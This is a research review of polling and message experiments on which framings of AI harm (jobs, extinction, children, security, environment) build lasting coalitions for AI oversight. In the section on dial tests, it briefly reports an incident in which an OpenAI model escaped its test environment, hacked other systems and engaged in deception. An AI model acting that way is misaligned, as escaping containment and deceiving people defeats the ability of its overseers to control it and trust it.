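# Which framings of AI harm build durable political coalitions for oversight

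## What it means for a framing to build a lasting coalition

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one harm, cause or remedy over others. People who want governments to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) can stress any of several harms. Their choice matters because each harm alarms different people and suggests a different law. Oversight here means binding outside checks on AI developers: required testing, incident reports, audits, liability for damage, or limits on development. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it also covers everyday chatbots and workplace software.

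Four frames recur in the American debate. The job-loss frame is the message that AI will displace workers or worsen their pay and conditions. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The extinction frame is the message that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. A campaigner might say that nobody will be able to switch off a machine that outthinks its makers. The child-safety frame is the message that AI products, especially chatbots, harm minors. A typical line is that no company should be free to sell a child a companion that encourages self-harm. The national-security frame is the message that AI helps hostile states or terrorists,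 or decides a contest with China, as in "whoever steals this model can build a weapon with it".

Both supporters and opponents of AI oversight use the national-security frame. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. So a voter who believes that AI will decide the contest with China could want either stricter control of American models or less regulation.

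The organizations that might take up these frames differ in what they are for:

- Labor unions bargain and lobby over jobs, pay and monitoring at work. The AFL-CIO is the largest US federation of them.
- AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety, work mainly on the danger that advanced AI escapes control or helps someone cause mass deaths.
- Child-safety groups, such as Common Sense Media, want age limits and legal duties for companies whose products children use.
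- Civil-rights and AI ethics groups, among them the AI Now Institute, concentrate on discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these.
- Security hawks in Congress and the think tanks want to keep advanced chips and models away from China and other rivals.
- AI companies lobby on the bills that would bind them, but not as a bloc: leaders of some frontier developers have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

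A coalition is a group of organizations that work together toward a shared policy goal while keeping their own aims. It is durable if its members keep working together after a first win or loss, after a counter-campaign, or after one of them is offered a separate deal.

### Five things that "it works" can mean

When campaigners say that a frame works, they may mean any of five results. *Agreement* means that people who hear the message support the policy. *Salience* is how important they think the issue is compared with others. *Mobilization* means that they act on it by signing petitions, making calls, donating, marching or voting. *Coalition* means that the frame brings organizations together, and *durability* means that the coalition lasts.

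None of these guarantees the next. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what an individual thinks about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. Their review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions in the database's public opinion surveys are about what people know and believe, rather than what they feel or do. So most of the evidence is about agreement, which is the easiest of the five to get.

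People can agree with a framing without AI mattering much to their vote, as polling on human control of AI shows. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults what the government should prioritize on AI. About eight in ten called keeping it under human control extremely or very important, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. That is about as much agreement as a message can get. Two weeks later AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. Only 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

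An invented case carries the same idea further along. Suppose a union and an AI safety group both campaign for a bill requiring outside tests of frontier models, under the slogan "keep humans in charge". The union's members take this to mean that a person, and not a program, should do the work and decide who loses a job. The safety researchers mean that engineers must be able to shut a model down. While the bill is a draft, nobody has to notice the difference. Then a legislator close to the industry offers the union a separate bill with retraining money and advance notice of layoffs, and no testing. If the union takes it, the slogan has won agreement and built a coalition, and the coalition has lasted exactly until somebody made one member an offer. (Different aims need not be fatal. Partners can also trade support because they want different things.)

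### American opinion in late 2026

Advocates of oversight already have broad public agreement that AI is moving too fast. Labow reports that in the September poll, 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Other pollsters worded the question differently and got similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, based on a February 2026 survey, 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly, even though Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. Fox News found that six in ten registered voters also thought AI was moving too fast.

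Answers to questions about AI in general are more mixed but lean the same way. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, leaving out any whose respondents had signed themselves up. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though wording changed the numbers a good deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% the reverse. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% said harm and 34% good. Strong feelings were mostly negative, with 17% telling Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

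Whether this concern is still growing depends on the survey question. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in 2026. Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults. Nearly four in ten adults in that survey said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. A campaigner who says the public is turning against AI can cite Gallup, but Pew's series suggests that much of the turn had happened by 2023.

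In February and March 2026, about 65% of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Even among the few who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Polls that make people choose between rival policies are a harder test of public support than either of these.

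Several of these results show majorities in both parties, which matters for any coalition that needs votes from both, but the margins are narrower among Republicans. The table lists the AP-NORC, Annenberg and Pew figures alongside two YouGov polls, one from around the start of June (YouGov, 2026) and one from September (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

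| Answer | When | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Roser, from Pew |
| AI risks are very serious | Sept 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
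| AI is developing too fast | Sept 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The polls don't show whether the partisan gap widened over the summer. It was five points on YouGov's question about pace and 22 on AP-NORC's, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, and YouGov draws on people who volunteer for its panel, the kind of sample Roser left out. But the share of Republicans who answered "too fast" or "too little" was only a few points above half in both the AP-NORC and Annenberg polls, so a framing that put off even a modest share of Republicans could eliminate that majority.

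AI is also less partisan than other issues, though by less than people sometimes suppose. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

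### Why agreement has not produced law

Despite numbers like these, Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, although some states have passed their own. A large part of the reason is that AI is not a priority for most voters. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29%, and fewer than 4% named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Later that month, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's ranking of issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Eileen Yam, who studies opinion on science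 for Pew, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public.

In the spring of 2026, the Washington newsletter Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Inflation and the cost of living were picked by 93%, and AI or data centers by 6%, with hardly any difference between the parties. Staff's beliefs about voters may affect a bill's chances as much as voters' actual views do, because an office that expects no one to vote on AI has little to fear from ignoring it.

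AI probably became somewhat more salient during 2026, but the available figures do not form a trend. The 35% who named AI in October could choose more than one important issue, whereas Pew's voters in July had to name a single issue unprompted. Concern about personal and local harms is better evidence of change. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs, so most people who foresee the harm still expect it to fall on somebody else. Data centers had become an issue in major races by October, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data center construction was extremely important to their vote. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed having one in their community.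 It may be easier to care about a nearby building than about the pace of a technology. But that concern does not help oversight of frontier AI unless someone connects the two, since a town can block a data center without anyone testing a model.

Political scientists' second explanation concerns who organizes. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Required testing of frontier models fits this pattern because a handful of companies would bear most of the cost and can pay lobbyists to resist it, while the benefit is spread thinly over the whole public. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to get its way on matters that voters ignore, and loses much of that advantage when they start paying attention.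 Advocates of oversight can therefore take two routes, making AI matter more to voters or recruiting organizations that already have members, money and lobbyists, such as unions and churches. Coalitions matter because of the second route, and a frame that works well for one route may work badly for the other.

Distrust of government complicates both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a national survey from 2023, found that people who saw more risk in AI more strongly supported both slowing its development and banning it outright. People who trusted the government more also showed more support for both, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions. These are correlations, and the data are old for this subject, but they suggest that fear of AI may not be enough where people doubt that officials could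 do anything useful about it. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters said they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI, while no more than 33% said so on any of the other eleven topics. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public first. The Pew result also means that neither party yet has a reputation on AI that it would lose by doing nothing.

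Finally, people can agree that AI is moving "too fast" without agreeing on a policy. A trucker who fears for his job, a parent worried about a chatbot and a researcher worried about losing control can all give a pollster that answer but want three different bills.

### The questions to ask, in order

Someone choosing a frame, or judging another person's choice, has to get through these:

1. Does the message change what people think? The usual test is a survey experiment, which shows randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. The difference from a control group is the treatment effect.
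2. Do the people it persuades also come to rank AI higher among their concerns, and do any of them act?
3. Does the harm lead to the policy the campaign wants? Alarm about children and chatbots points readily to age checks, and much less readily to audits of frontier models.
4. Which organizations will join because of this frame, and which will stay away or leave?
5. What will opponents do once the campaign looks like winning, and who will still be there afterwards? They may spend heavily in elections, offer one member a separate deal, or seek preemption, a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws.

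## How messages are tested, and how the framings rank against each other

Several tests compare messages about jobs, children and extinction, but they disagree about which message ranks first. An American ranking from October 2025 put jobs first, while a British experiment from March 2026 put environmental damage first. Both put extinction last. How far advocates can trust these results depends on what the researchers asked people to do, because a message's rank can change with the kind of test.

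### Four ways to test a message

MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a method for ranking messages. People pick the most and least compelling messages from a short list, then repeat this with other lists. In the simplest scoring, researchers subtract the number of times people picked a message as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Making people choose avoids a common problem with rating questions, where they give almost everything a high score. The method is also inexpensive because each person makes many choices. But it has no control group, so it can show which messages people prefer but not whether any of them changed people's minds.

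A survey experiment can show whether a message changes people's opinions. It randomly assigns some people to read the message and others to a control group that reads nothing or an unrelated text, so a difference in their answers too big for chance must come from the message. The usual weakness is that people answer a few minutes after reading, without hearing opposing arguments, and that the experiment records what they say rather than what they do.

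People who tick "very likely to sign" may be flattering themselves or trying to please the interviewer, so some researchers add a real action to the experiment, such as a petition that people sign with their own name or a payment that they can give away. This records what people do as well as what they say they would do, but the action is small, and they take it while completing a survey they were paid to answer.

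In a dial-test focus group, people turn a dial up or down while listening to a speech or watching an advertisement, and afterwards a moderator asks them why. The method is good at finding the sentence that loses the audience. Its percentages mean little, because the groups are small, recruiters choose who comes, and participants hear one another's opinions.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) combined focus groups, a survey of 2,774 British adults and real-time testing of five policy messages.

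### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose 250 people read a message about jobs, another 250 read nothing, and about half of each group would support a testing law anyway. Even if the message does nothing, support in the two groups will rarely be exactly equal. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or about 4.5 percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of seeing one where there is none. That requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or a little over 12 points here. With 3,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the detectable effect to about 3.6.

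Few short texts move political opinion by 12 points. If the jobs message really raises support by five points, an experiment with 250 people per group has about a one in five chance of detecting it. With groups that size, a difference must be almost nine points to be statistically significant, so an experiment that does detect the effect will exaggerate it. A campaigner who hears that a message "moved opinion by ten points" needs to know how many people were tested to judge the claim.

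Ranking two effective messages takes far more people than showing that one of them works. If a message about jobs raises support by five points and one about children raises it by three, researchers need about 9,800 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Messages also have little room to raise agreement where most people already agree. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. So a message may fail to increase support for regulation because nearly everyone it could persuade is already in favor. That is a good reason to test what people prefer to hear or what they would do, as the studies below did.

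### Jobs in America, the environment in Britain

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) produced the American ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk (their name for the extinction frame and related frames), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking from a sample of about a thousand people.

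Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. The three messages about children also differed least from one another, so a campaign on that theme depends less on finding exactly the right words. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of the four, and existential risk scored lowest. The mental health average is somewhat misleading because it was lowered by a single message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without that message, the theme scored about zero.

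The order varied with age and politics:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to children and jobs.
- Those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.
- Weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is a slight overstatement because it placed fourth among people under 25. That placement may be luck, since the sample of 1,063 contains few people in that age group.

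The focus groups that accompanied the ranking give reason for caution about the winning message, which was about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with that view could choose the jobs message as the most compelling of four and still respond by signing up for a course rather than taking political action.

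In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. The lab also offered them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. It reported mobilization index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

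The result for the environment may have surprised the lab as well. When it sought money for the project on Manifund, a site where charities raise funds, it gave job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk as examples of harms to test, but did not mention the environment.

The lab presumably set the top scorer to 100 and measured the others against it. A score of 14 would then mean about a seventh of the environmental message's effect, but the index doesn't show how large that effect was. If reading about the environment raised the share of people signing by 14 percentage points, a seventh of that is two points, which could matter in a national campaign. If it raised signing by 3.5 points, a seventh is half a point. The proposal on Manifund planned eight experimental groups. If the lab kept to eight, each had about 430 people, and the experiment could reliably detect differences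 in signing only above roughly eight points. The wide gap between the environment and extinction is therefore more believable than the order of jobs and relationships in the middle.

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab had expected anger to matter. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. But the lab assigned people to read about harms, not to feel angry, so the people who get angry about AI may simply also be people inclined to sign petitions. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, 2025) found that outrage helped petitions spread but did not predict how many signatures they got, so campaigners can't assume that shares and reposts mean people are acting. Both findings could be right, because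 outrage in a petition's text is different from anger in its reader.

### Real incidents and catastrophic risk

Neither ranking shows what might make a catastrophic warning more convincing, but dial tests suggest one answer. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20.

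In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

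The incident is the most likely explanation for the change, but Engagious also altered other things between rounds. In the August script, it admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them. The claim that replaced it, that AI is dehumanizing, did better. The firm's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the dial scores. A survey experiment that changed only the passage about the incident would be a much stronger test and wouldn't be expensive.

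The July groups also supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These were:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centers.

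Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were warmer toward specific rules, such as requirements for testing and incident reports, than toward "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. If the pattern holds outside a focus group, a campaign can win agreement on such rules without first convincing anyone that AI might kill them. It might still need that fear, or another, to make people care enough to act.

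Engagious also tested an opposing script full of promises about health, food, economic growth and tireless AI tutors, and participants did not believe most of it. This is only somewhat encouraging for advocates, because an industry campaign could use its best argument and leave out the implausible promises.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI harm and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. Readers rated the individual cases as more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis this vividness explained the difference. So the way a message presents a harm can matter as well as which harm it describes. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that theme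 mattered more than tactics, and their storytelling messages did poorly, but the messages they tested were very short and left little room for a story.

### Why the rankings differ, and what last place means

The American ranking, the British experiment and the dial tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Seismic Foundation and partners | Social Change Lab | Engagious |
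| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 | United States, July and August 2026 |
| People | 1,063 | 3,467 | Focus groups, number not given |
| Task | Pick the best and worst of four short messages | Read about an AI harm, report willingness to act, choose whether to sign a petition | Turn a dial during a long script, then discuss it |
| Environment | Not among the themes | First | Data centers, as part of the script |
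| Children | Second | Not a separate harm | Part of the script |
| Extinction | Last | Last | Conservatives found it plausible only after hearing of a real incident |

The choice of harms tested probably matters most. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test the environment, so they could not compare it with jobs. Social Change Lab asked about relationships but had no separate message on children. Nobody knows how a message on children would have ranked in Britain, or how one on the environment would have placed in the American ranking.

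The studies also gave respondents different tasks. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, but they asked respondents to choose the most "compelling" message. People can agree with a message and be moved by it without planning to act on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey from June 2025, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Social Change Lab's index ranks jobs above relationships, with a wider gap between them.

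News also affects the results. The British fieldwork overlapped with the scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people. Anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers that week. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living in the United States probably helped the jobs messages, and that worries about global security raised the scores for messages about weapons. Either ranking could change within a year.

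Extinction came last in both rankings despite these differences, which is the most solid result so far. But the rankings don't show whether extinction messages have an effect, because a MaxDiff only compares messages with each other. Every vote for a best message comes with a vote for a worst one, so the scores balance out around zero and some messages must fall below it, however good they all are. If four messages would raise the share of people signing a petition by nine, eight, seven and six points, people who could sense the difference would pick the last as worst every time, although it works two-thirds as well as the first. A MaxDiff would also produce a winner from four messages that had no effect. Experiments with control groups can test whether the extinction frame has an effect, and Hoes and Gilardi found in theirs that stories about existential risk do raise concern about catastrophe.

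Extinction's last-place ranking matters to a campaign that has only one slogan, because the campaign would lose more support by choosing extinction than by choosing jobs. This assumes that the jobs slogan would lead to the same law, which is a separate question.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction framing does badly because people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate a danger with no precedent to their own lives. These are reasonable guesses from research on other subjects, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of public warnings, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in a chatbot was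 in the news. They admit that search data is a weak measure of political interest, though it does record what people looked up without a pollster prompting them.

The groups that ran the rankings have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public needs mobilizing, and they present their message test as "experimental validation" of their earlier case against leading with extinction. They do accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they say that warning moved them to act. Social Change Lab wanted evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It also studies the climate movement and receives money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which may be relevant when the environment ranks first. Random assignment and a registered plan leave it less room to favor a result. Engagious names no sponsor, but it sets out to identify a "compelling narrative in support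 of safety guardrails".

This kind of bias would be hard to see in the data because most of it would enter earlier, when people write the messages. The test used three short messages to represent all possible ways of talking about extinction. People who already think a theme is hopeless may not write the best version of it.

### Data centers and the environmental frame

The environment's first-place ranking is harder to dismiss because academics with no obvious stake in AI campaigning have also found that environmental messages affect support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used a grant from a Canadian public research council to run a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans, described in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They planned for at least 394 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about ten percentage points on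 an evenly split yes-or-no question.

Some participants read that AI could use as much energy as whole countries, and that adding it to every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as Ireland uses. Others read that AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions in American buildings. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientist and the other a news article. A control group read nothing.

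Both messages had large effects on people's beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average view of AI's effect on the environment was 8.5, slightly positive. The negative message lowered it by 29 points and the positive one raised it by 21. Effects on policy views were much smaller. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 in the control group, on a scale of the same length, and the negative message raised it by 5.4 points. The increase was statistically significant in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance (p = 0.027), but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

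The negative message also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it was entirely about electricity. Concern about one harm apparently carried over to AI in general. This is mildly hopeful for anyone who wants to build on concern about data centers to win oversight of frontier models, but Brodeur and colleagues asked about environmental regulation, not testing or audits. Their list of questions also has none about party, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Republicans reacted differently.

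The experiment's positive message lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. When the message cited a news article, support fell by six points, a significant drop. Industry messages about efficient buildings may therefore be able to undo much of the support that campaigners gain by talking about electricity.

Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The dial tests, where conservatives rejected warnings from executives, don't necessarily contradict this, because the executives were asking people to trust a prediction about their own products, while the scientists and journalists were reporting facts about electricity use.

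Data centers have produced the largest local protests connected with AI. In 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a project.

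By comparison, about 300 people joined a march through London in February 2026 that *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Only half of them came from PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction. The rest came from Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harms AI already causes. The comparison is not quite fair, since marching takes much longer than signing a petition. The Pennsylvanians were also asking for something their local board could do, which was to refuse a building, while no board in London can stop OpenAI from training a model.

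That may explain much of the difference. People who oppose a data center are objecting to electricity bills, water use, noise and its appearance, and they know which officials to pressure and when the vote is. The carbon footprint of AI as a whole gives them no such local harms, officials or vote to focus on. So "the environmental frame" covers at least two messages, one about a nearby building and one about the planet, and strong opposition to the building is not evidence that the message about the planet would work equally well. The local message also makes coalitions harder to hold together because it divides unions, some of whose members build data centers.

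### Persuading people and getting them to act

Most message tests measure attitudes, on the assumption that whichever message changes the most minds will also produce the most action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* and found no support for it. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. With some participants, the model argued for one of eight real petitions, on causes including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group talked with it about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

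The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match, was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

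Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, though the increase was still 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

These results do not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With only 15 conditions, a true correlation of around 0.5 could easily produce a measured one near zero, and with eight conditions the uncertainty is greater. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the style of argument and did not compare one AI harm with another. Still, anyone who wants to use a ranking of attitudes to predict who will sign, call or march now needs evidence that it can predict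 those actions.

They also found that the messages affected attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and affected signing mainly among people who did. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it fits the distinction political scientists have long drawn between persuasion and mobilization. Because majorities already say that AI is moving too fast, many campaigns for oversight need mobilization more than persuasion. They need to know which message gets a worried parent or warehouse worker to phone a senator, and they may choose the wrong one if they rely on a test that reports average changes in opinion.

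Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people's attention. Their participants were paid to have a conversation, and once they did, every strategy produced signatures. Members of the public are not paid to read a leaflet about AI, so a frame may be useful because it gets them to stop and listen. None of these tests measured that effect, since all of them began with people who had already agreed to take part.

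## Job loss

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and messages about jobs came first in the American ranking. But people who worry about work can want different things. Some want checks on what AI companies build. Others want the government to tax those who gain from AI and support people who lose their jobs. Still others ask nothing of the government and retrain. A campaign for oversight needs to know which of these responses a warning about jobs produces.

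### A warning tested in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase the number.

Then 3,304 people read nothing, while about 2,700 each read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one predicted some of each and promised both. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

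Participants then said whether and why politicians should intervene on automation and AI, which of nine policies they favored, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each written to match one of the statements. On the last screen, they could click a link and actually sign.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign something. The statements changed the answers by this many percentage points:

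| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of the balanced and optimistic statements. The pessimistic statement, which is similar to what a campaigner on jobs would use, did not reduce willingness to sign. Its true effect could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. So the experiment gives no reason to think that warning people about jobs discourages them from acting, and little reason to think it encourages them to act.

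The politicians' promises may be part of the explanation. The experiment's preregistration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI*, includes part of the balanced statement, in which the speaker commits to "thoughtful interventions" and a "fair and just transition". Someone who has just heard a politician promise to deal with a problem may see less need for a petition. A union organizer or a campaigner, who can't make such promises, might get a better response from the same warning, but nobody in this experiment read a warning from either.

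Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign and about 3% did, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes. Inconvenience accounts for some of the drop. The polling company would not allow the link to appear next to the question, so people had to remember to sign at the end of the survey. Signing rates can be much higher, as more than a quarter of the people in Social Change Lab's British experiment signed a real petition. Of those who did sign in the present study, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table's last column shows effects on what people said they would do.

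Support for political intervention was also not tied to any particular policy. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. The clearest difference was in support for taxing companies that use robots, which was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who were optimistic beforehand. Those who were already pessimistic had less to learn from it. This resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that messages change the opinions of people who disagree and the actions of people who already agree. People over 65 were an exception, as the statement raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points. Older Americans had also responded strongly to jobs in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. With this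 many subgroups, one such result can arise by chance, but it would be easy to check.

In December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The statements no longer had a detectable effect on the policies people wanted. The effect of three paragraphs was unlikely to last through an American election and the fall of a German government. But a campaign about jobs would also have to compete with political news, so it would need to keep repeating its message, and the experiment doesn't show whether repetition works.

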